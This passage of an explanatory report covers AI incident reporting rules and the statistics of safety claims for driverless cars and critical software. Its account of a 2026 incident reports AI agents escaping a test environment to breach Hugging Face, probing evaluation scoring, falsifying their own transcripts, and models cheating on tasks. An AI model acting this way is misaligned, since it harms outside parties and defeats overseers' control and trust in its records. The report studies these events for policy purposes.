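- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
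- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't apply if the developer was running an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Illinois uses the same definition. Congress has considered narrower measures, including 2024 bills on voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Wei and Heim found that none had become law by July 2025. Federal law still did not require anyone to report dangerous AI incidents in September 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

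### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The breach harmed an outside company, and it is a useful test of the reporting rules because OpenAI had not intended it.

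The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and said so publicly the next day. A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would therefore have started a week after the attack ended. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to tell the state.

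California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is a plausible reading of the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply that clause to the incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to complete the task rather than deceiving anyone. The exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply, because the evaluation was designed to test hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk, since a breach with limited financial damage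 falls far short of mass casualties.

Their main objection is that a developer often can't settle these questions without an investigation. The law requires the answers before a report is due, even though the purpose of a report is to let the authorities decide whether to investigate. A year without reports in California could therefore mean that there were no escapes from test environments, or that there were dozens that injured nobody.

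OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but it was unclear whether the law required this. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular use, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. The only part of the definition that plausibly fits the breach is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report it.

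The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a broader definition of reportable incidents that includes serious cybersecurity breaches. So does the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this reading fits the purpose of the Act, although neither document binds companies or courts.

The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was the main cause of the breach, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch think that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a proper report would also have to cover the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been more doubtful. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release,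 and MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that this uncertainty affects what gets reported. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. An official count based on such reports would depend partly on how each company's lawyers interpret the Act.

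### What outside investigators could examine

In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a short investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face breach behaved, reasoned and collaborated. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the event. In July, Arnold and Llerena said the agents had sought the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. A developer relying on the first explanation might guard the answers better, which would do little to prevent the behaviour METR described. The brief summary California requires would probably not have revealed the difference.

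But the investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. GovAI calls the investigations limited and voluntary, and says their scope left important questions unanswered. The EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to order one. Arnold and Llerena had listed what outsiders would need to know, including how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether similar events had given it earlier warning.

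Some of the agents had also falsified their own transcripts, so investigators couldn't treat the logs as the neutral record they normally assume. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents, and rules on which data developers must keep. Logs that agents can't edit would be a good first step.

### Objections to wider duties

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could cover loss-of-control incidents like this one. In November, his expert panel proposed widening reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

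Companies would have to spend time on reports while still containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a simple notice at first and the details later, with periodic reports for less urgent events. Duplication may be a larger burden. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. As an alternative, they point to the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of spills and rail accidents at a single contact point and forwards them to the right agency. Their paper doesn't attempt a full cost-benefit analysis of a wider reporting duty.

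A low threshold could also make the few important reports hard to find among trivial ones. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) proposes to avoid this by listing observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or unauthorised copying of unreleased weights. Companies would report these events whether or not harm resulted, and would not have to judge how much catastrophic risk had increased.

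That works well for cyberattacks, but another item on LawAI's list, a model's "circumvention of its developer's controls", could cover many events. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to get around a restriction inside a test counted, a regulator might receive thousands of reports about events that never affected anyone. The regulator could ask for individual reports only when a model reaches an outside system, and for regular totals of the rest. If developers also reported how many agents they had run and for how long, the regulator could turn those totals into rates. Reports under SB 53 can't provide rates because the law doesn't require that information.

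Legal exposure is harder to deal with. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Companies that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, which leaves everyone with less evidence. The EU's Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but companies can still face penalties for what they report.

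GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. A broad safe harbour could let a careless developer avoid responsibility by reporting early. A narrower one might protect reports of near misses, where nobody needs compensation, while keeping liability for harm and penalties for concealment. It would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because that breach harmed a third party.

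Developers also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the public receives only an annual summary. LawAI argues that the law restricts sharing too much, because the state can't pass a report to other developers exposed to the same failure. It recommends confidential alerts to those companies and anonymised findings for everyone else. These measures would help prevent repeat incidents, but outsiders would still struggle to check whether the reports were complete.

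If California starts counting escapes that injure nobody, its annual totals before and after the change won't be comparable unless it keeps publishing the number of incidents that meet the old definition.

### Incidents with more than one system

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by reacting to each other, without explicit coordination between the companies. Each algorithm could have worked as its maker intended. The paper also cites an attack that hackers split into tasks that each looked harmless, so no single task would clearly have been reportable.

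The Act leaves some room for shared causes, since it covers incidents that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. In practice, though, each provider sees only its own system's logs. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, but a single company ran them all and could reconstruct their actions. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each company might have found only a few odd messages and nothing that looked like a serious incident.

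Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover interactions and cumulative harm, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. Outside reports would help when a victim can see damage that no provider can. They would help less with the fuel prices, because a driver who pays a few cents too much can't tell that algorithms are responsible. A gradual price rise also has no clear date to start a 15-day deadline. To detect such harm, a regulator would have to collect prices across the whole market and compare them over time, even if nobody had reported an incident.

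## How much operation does it take to support a claimed failure rate?

Even if every incident is reported, a record of few or no incidents is good evidence of safety only if the system has operated for long enough. The lower the failure rate an operator claims, the farther a driverless fleet with no deaths must have driven to support the claim. For the lowest rates, no feasible amount of driving is enough.

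### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *r* on each unit of exposure, such as a mile driven, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, an assessor needs a record so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of producing it. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

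*n* = 2.996 / *r*, or about 3 / *r*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails on fewer than one scan in 1,000 takes about 3,000 scans without a failure. The 95% means that a tool with a higher failure rate would pass this test at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular tool meets the claim, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Federal statistics for 2013 gave 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Fleets have since grown, and at the 2025 pace that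 Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated, driverless cars in the United States would cover that distance in about a year and a half.

If someone dies during the test, the fleet must drive more miles to support the claim. The record must be long enough that a fleet with the human fatality rate would have only a 5% chance of causing one death or none. If *m* is the number of deaths expected at that rate, the chance is e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.74. That takes about 435 million miles, and each further death increases the required mileage.

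| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These figures assume that the company fixes the mileage in advance. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles, has one death, and then extends the test to 435 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

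It takes much longer to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. RAND's approximate formula does fail for small numbers. With one death, it would require only about 243 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed with no deaths. But the approximation hardly affects the 5 billion figure, because a fleet driving that far would have about 43 deaths on average, and an exact calculation for 43 deaths gives 5.1 billion miles. The 275 million figure doesn't use the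 approximation.

Supporting a claimed rate takes far less driving for less severe events. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough for reported crashes. A fleet's operator can therefore support a claim about injuries long before one about deaths. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, since a car that avoids minor collisions in town might still fail badly at high speed.

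### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound holds only if the test resembles real use, the system stays the same, failures are independent of each other, and someone notices every failure.

Unrepresentative testing can let a dangerous system pass. Suppose a driverless car has one fifth of the human death rate on dry roads but ten times the human rate in snow, and a tenth of its real driving will be in snow. Its overall death rate is then 18% higher than a human driver's. If the company tests it only on dry roads, it has about a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

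A software update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. If a fleet drives 200 million miles, receives an update and drives another 75 million, all without a death, the new version's record supports only a claim of fewer than 4 deaths per 100 million miles. The earlier miles may still be useful evidence, but adding the two distances assumes that the update made nothing worse.

RAND's benchmark counts deaths, not fatal crashes, so the formula treats a crash that kills four people as four separate failures, even though those deaths are not independent. Shared conditions are a bigger problem. A million miles driven in the same mild month are a poor test of how the car performs in winter, even if the individual miles look independent.

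If a fraction *u* of failures goes unreported, the number of units without a reported failure needed to support a claimed rate *r* rises from 3 / *r* to 3 / ((1 − *u*) × *r*). For road deaths, *u* is probably close to zero, but in the earlier hospital example, where complaints revealed fewer than one in 500 missed scans, it was close to one. If that hospital group had gone a year without any complaints, its 100,000 urgent scans would have provided no more evidence than about 200 checked scans with no misses. The group could then claim a miss rate below about 1.5%, not the 0.003% that a simple count would suggest.

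### Rates too low to test

Aircraft controls and similar systems have to meet much stricter targets than cars. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system running continuously, or 34 years for ten thousand copies.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot demonstrate such rates. Their example set an even stricter limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure would be too little data for a reliable estimate.

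Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% over six bug removals. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

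Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at the same time. If each version fails once in a million runs, the versions run once per second and their failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But different teams can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Such an experiment can disprove independence, but confirming it for a system with a very low failure rate would take as long as testing the whole system.

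Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the writers of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognised the same difficulty. A claim beyond these limits therefore needs evidence besides operation, such as a proof that part of the design is correct.

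### What a clean record predicts

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine an operating record with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the system has operated. They then multiply each probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record, and rescale the results to add up to one. The resulting posterior distribution gives more weight than the prior did to the rates that fit the record well.

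The choice of prior matters a great deal when the record contains few failures or none. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how little a clean record is worth to someone with almost no prior knowledge. Suppose the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely at first, and the system then runs for a time *T* without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing works out as

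*T* / (*T* + *t*).

When *t* equals *T*, this probability is one half, so a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only even odds of driving another 275 million without one. Its chance of avoiding a death is about 91% over the next 27.5 million miles and about 9% over the next 2.75 billion.

The even odds depend partly on the prior. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. An assessor cannot tell from the driving record which prior is right. Picking one because it is conventional or simplifies the algebra may add unjustified assumptions.

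### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids having to pick a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars that works as follows:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. In this case they have confidence *θ* that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal *g*, and they are certain that it is not below some tiny floor, because tyres and engines can always fail.
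2. The assessor considers every prior distribution that fits these beliefs. There are infinitely many.
3. Among these, they look for the prior that leaves the least confidence, after the driving record, that the death rate is below the claimed rate *r*.
4. They report that lowest confidence. Every other prior that fits their beliefs gives at least as much.

For a record with no deaths, it is fairly easy to see what the least favourable prior looks like. It puts all of the confidence *θ* exactly at *g*, since a car that only just meets the goal gets the least credit for a clean record. It puts the remaining doubt, 1 − *θ*, just above *r*. A car there fails the claim by the narrowest margin, so a clean record does the least to rule it out. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

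*θ*e^(−*gn*) / (*θ*e^(−*gn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*rn*)).

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as *r* and set the goal 100 times lower. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence would need 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other two rows of this table.

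| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The assessor with 90% prior confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cars and needs 19 to 1, so the driving record only has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. The record is therefore weak evidence on its own, and most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior.

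With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion by Zhao and colleagues' general formula. The least favourable prior changes to one in which the good cars sit at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. A death is almost impossible for such a car, so even one is strong evidence that the car being tested isn't one of them. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the floor, which nobody can measure. If the floor were one death per thousand billion miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles.

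If the assessor's only stated belief concerns the goal *g*, the method also cannot support a claim stricter than *g*, no matter how much driving without failures is observed, because the assessor has given no reason to expect a lower failure rate.

CBI is more practical for systems with looser targets. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that work in restricted industrial or agricultural sites, with a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and a claim of one per 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 for the simple zero-failure bound. A company could easily drive either distance, so an assessor who doubts the prior can ask for the longer test.

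### Justifying the prior confidence

The main objection to the method is that a developer could avoid an expensive road test by stating high confidence in the system beforehand. In the table, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal needs no driving. CBI protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an inflated value of *θ*.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on a backup system simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software goes wrong. The assessor would start with the fraction of similar backups, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use, then lower that figure to allow for weaknesses in the data. Failure-free simulation could raise it again, to the extent that the simulation is realistic.

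This approach is sensible for a nuclear protection system, whose predecessors have been used for decades, but it is harder to apply to a driverless car. Few comparable backups have a long public record, and a backup can only respond to dangers that the car detects. The learned software also makes different mistakes as it changes, so the backup faces situations that its past record may not cover. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong prior beliefs.

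Being 90% confident that a new technology meets a goal 100 times better than human driving is a very strong prior belief. An assessor without evidence for it should use a lower *θ*. At 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's, so below that level, using the prior knowledge makes the test longer than ignoring it.

### Enlarging a fleet in stages

An operator can put its first car on the road before proving a lifetime failure rate, by estimating how likely the next month is to pass without a death and choosing the fleet size accordingly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed this approach in 2022 and called it "confidence bootstrapping". According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the operator uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate a lower bound on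 the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Exposure stays small at first, and safe operation then improves the bound for later stages.

As a simplified example of how the bound grows, suppose the assessor again has 90% confidence that the cars meet the very low goal, and that a stage is short enough for a car meeting the goal to have almost no chance of causing a death. Before any driving, the chance of a death-free stage is only guaranteed to be at least 90%, because cars that miss the goal could be extremely dangerous. That minimum rises to 97.4% after a death-free record as long as the next stage, and to 99.6% after one ten times as long as the next stage.

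These figures are much better than the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for someone with no prior knowledge. An operator could also use them to decide how fast to expand. If it accepts at most a 1% chance of a death in each stage, it could increase its total mileage by about a quarter each time. Doubling the total at every stage would mean accepting a chance of up to 2.6%. The first stage needs some other protection, such as a supervising driver, because the bound there is no better than the assessor's opinion.

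Deploying in stages limits how many people are exposed if the prior confidence is misplaced, but that confidence still needs to be justified. If it is 50%, the guaranteed chance of operating as long again without a failure falls from 97.4% to 83%. The bound also applies only while the cars and their operating conditions stay the same, and companies often change those conditions by expanding into new cities.

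### Failures that come in clusters

All of these calculations treat each mile or decision as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons why failures may cluster. A car may meet a run of similar situations that it handles badly, one error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause others, or conditions may get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

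When errors cluster, a long run of correct decisions can be very weak evidence of a low error rate. If errors are independent, about 300 correct decisions in a row are enough to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. Now suppose that operating conditions change only once every 10,000 decisions, and that the system gets every decision wrong in 1% of conditions and every decision right in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it has about a 99% chance of getting 300 consecutive decisions right. Ruling out a 1% error rate would then take error-free operation in about 300 separate sets of conditions, or 3 million decisions.

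Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to let the assessor doubt that trials are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes still cautious enough. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system should not test it, because even good results will eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, the assessor ended up less confident in a system with no failures than in one with a few.

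An example from Salako and Muhammad shows how a longer error-free record can reduce confidence in a claimed failure rate. The goal is one error in 10,000 decisions, and the claim is one in 100. Confidence in the claim first rises as error-free decisions accumulate, but if the assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, it later falls towards zero. After 100,000 decisions, a system that only just met the goal should have made about ten errors, so a perfect record is surprising. One explanation is that a much worse system has operated only in easy conditions. A few scattered errors would make that explanation less plausible.

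This result again depends on the least favourable prior, so an assessor need not accept it as a realistic forecast. But it is a reason to record when conditions change, as well as the number of miles or decisions. Records showing that a fleet drove safely through 300 different storms are much better evidence than the same mileage with no weather records.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

Coarse logs can also mislead a careful assessor. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor inside a driverless car that checks each driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, all made in similar conditions, the monitor raises two false alarms, misses two hazards and gets the rest right.

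Judging whether each of the monitor's decisions was right also takes work. When the monitor allows a plan, the car's later movements usually show whether that was safe. When it intervenes, the assessor has to work out what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad assume in their analysis that these judgements are correct.

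If the log records only that four errors occurred, anywhere from none to four of them could be missed hazards. The 95% upper limit on the rate of missed hazards could then be anywhere from one in 16,700 decisions to one in 5,500. If the log also records the type of each error, the limit is one in 7,900.

Salako and Muhammad used CBI to bound the overall error rate, with both types of error counted together. They found that after even one error, a log that omits the type of error can make the assessor far too optimistic, despite CBI's worst-case reasoning. If there are no errors, logs with and without the type give the same result. In one of their cases, the monitor makes an error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log includes the type of error, the monitor then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as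 many as the log without the type would suggest. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

The log of 50,000 decisions shows how this happens. Suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the monitor makes at most 4 errors per 10,000 decisions, believes that neither type of error is rarer than one in a million, and wants to claim at most 6 errors per 10,000. Salako and Muhammad's formulas give at least 99.99% confidence in the claim with the coarse log, but guarantee only about 80% with the detailed log.

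The difference arises because the assessor's beliefs allow for a monitor that meets its target while almost never raising a false alarm and missing nearly 4 hazards in every 10,000 decisions. Such a monitor would miss about 20 hazards in 50,000 decisions on average, and would be very unlikely to raise two false alarms. The mismatch with this pattern is visible only in the detailed log. The detailed log is therefore strong evidence against this kind of good monitor, which makes a bad one more probable.

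The 80% figure is low because it comes from comparing a peculiar good monitor with a bad one, both of which fit the log poorly. An assessor could fairly call it too pessimistic, since four errors in 50,000 decisions give an ordinary 95% upper limit of about 1.8 per 10,000, well inside the claim. But to dismiss the peculiar monitor, the assessor needs evidence against it. If tests of similar monitors showed that neither type of error was rarer than one in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence would rise from 80% to 99.7%.

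An assessor who has only the coarse log can still be cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible split of the four errors by type and reporting the lowest. Under the original assumptions, the lowest is close to zero and occurs when all four errors are the same type. Recording the type of each error, which takes one extra word, would raise the confidence the assessor could defend to about 80%.

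## What do crash records show about driverless cars?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody behind the wheel. Those are enough miles to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but too few to say much about deaths. The comparison is possible because a federal order requires companies to report crashes and Waymo chooses to publish its mileage.

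### The federal reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out which crashes companies must report. It binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. It treats automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, differently from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it, and if the crash had one of these results:

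| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, if the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |

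The five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company has to report even if it hasn't verified the facts. A crash can be reportable even if the company's car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that its driving contributed. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

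NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal details and the day of the crash. Companies can also ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the automation, the written narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a car crashed in conditions it was designed for, or whether one software version accounts for most of a company's crashes.

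NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The August 2021 amendment moved reporting to a new filing system without changing what companies had to report, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, made larger changes, including to the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about the worst crashes anyway.

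The same amendment removed many minor crashes from the record, mostly ones in which another vehicle bumped a driverless car and did little damage. It also ended most duplicate reports, so crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that reports per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025, but the amendment may account for part of that fall.

Companies also no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have no crashes to report, so an analyst can't tell from the order's data whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment for doing little about under-reporting. NHTSA says it looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

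The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA considered fourteen public comments and kept it unchanged. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to collect total mileage and near misses, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This could still change under a permanent regulation, which NHTSA had earlier said might require fleet sizes and mileage, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. The regulation was still on the government's agenda in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

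### Building a human benchmark

Comparing Waymo's reported crashes per mile with police statistics would be unfair to Waymo, because it has to report very small bumps that people seldom call the police about. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful comparison, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It comes from Waymo's own research programme and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo uses the same method for its current figures.

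The researchers took the Waymo crashes from the reports to NHTSA and the crashes of human-driven cars from state police records. They chose outcomes that both sets of records capture reasonably well: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death.

A driverless fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, rather than the number of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Compared with the 1.9 figure, a fleet with an average crash rate would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often as people do.

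The benchmark also has to cover the same kind of driving. Waymo's covers passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, and leaves out freeways. Crash rates also vary within a county, and where a taxi service drives depends on where its customers are. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same split would average 4.8. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by Waymo's mileage there.

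The last step corrects for human crashes that weren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo leaves the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries uncorrected.

Over the 56.7 million miles, Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the benchmark for all three outcomes. The largest reduction in the number of crashes was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of eleven crash types, although they could have missed a modest increase in the rarer types.

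### The figures to June 2026

Waymo's current data give 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82.12%. Those two figures imply 183 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,024, so the reduction is

1 − 183 / 1,024 = 0.82.

If crashes are independent, a count of 183 is consistent with a long-run average between about 157 and 212. Dividing both by 1,024 gives a 95% interval for the reduction of 79% to 85%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's count. The benchmark draws on billions of miles of human driving, so chance hardly affects it, but mistakes in building it could shift the estimated reduction by more than three percentage points.

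For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo's rate is 0.01 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21. The published reduction of about 95% corresponds to three crashes where 58 were expected, and the same calculation gives an interval of 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has a police report confirming the severity. If three more crashes qualified, the reduction would be 90%.

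The results for individual cities depend heavily on how badly people drive there. The last column of this table shows Waymo's figures without the correction for unreported human crashes.

| | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
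| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Their reduction in crashes relative to the human benchmark is still larger in San Francisco, because that benchmark is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix.

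### The insurance institute's study

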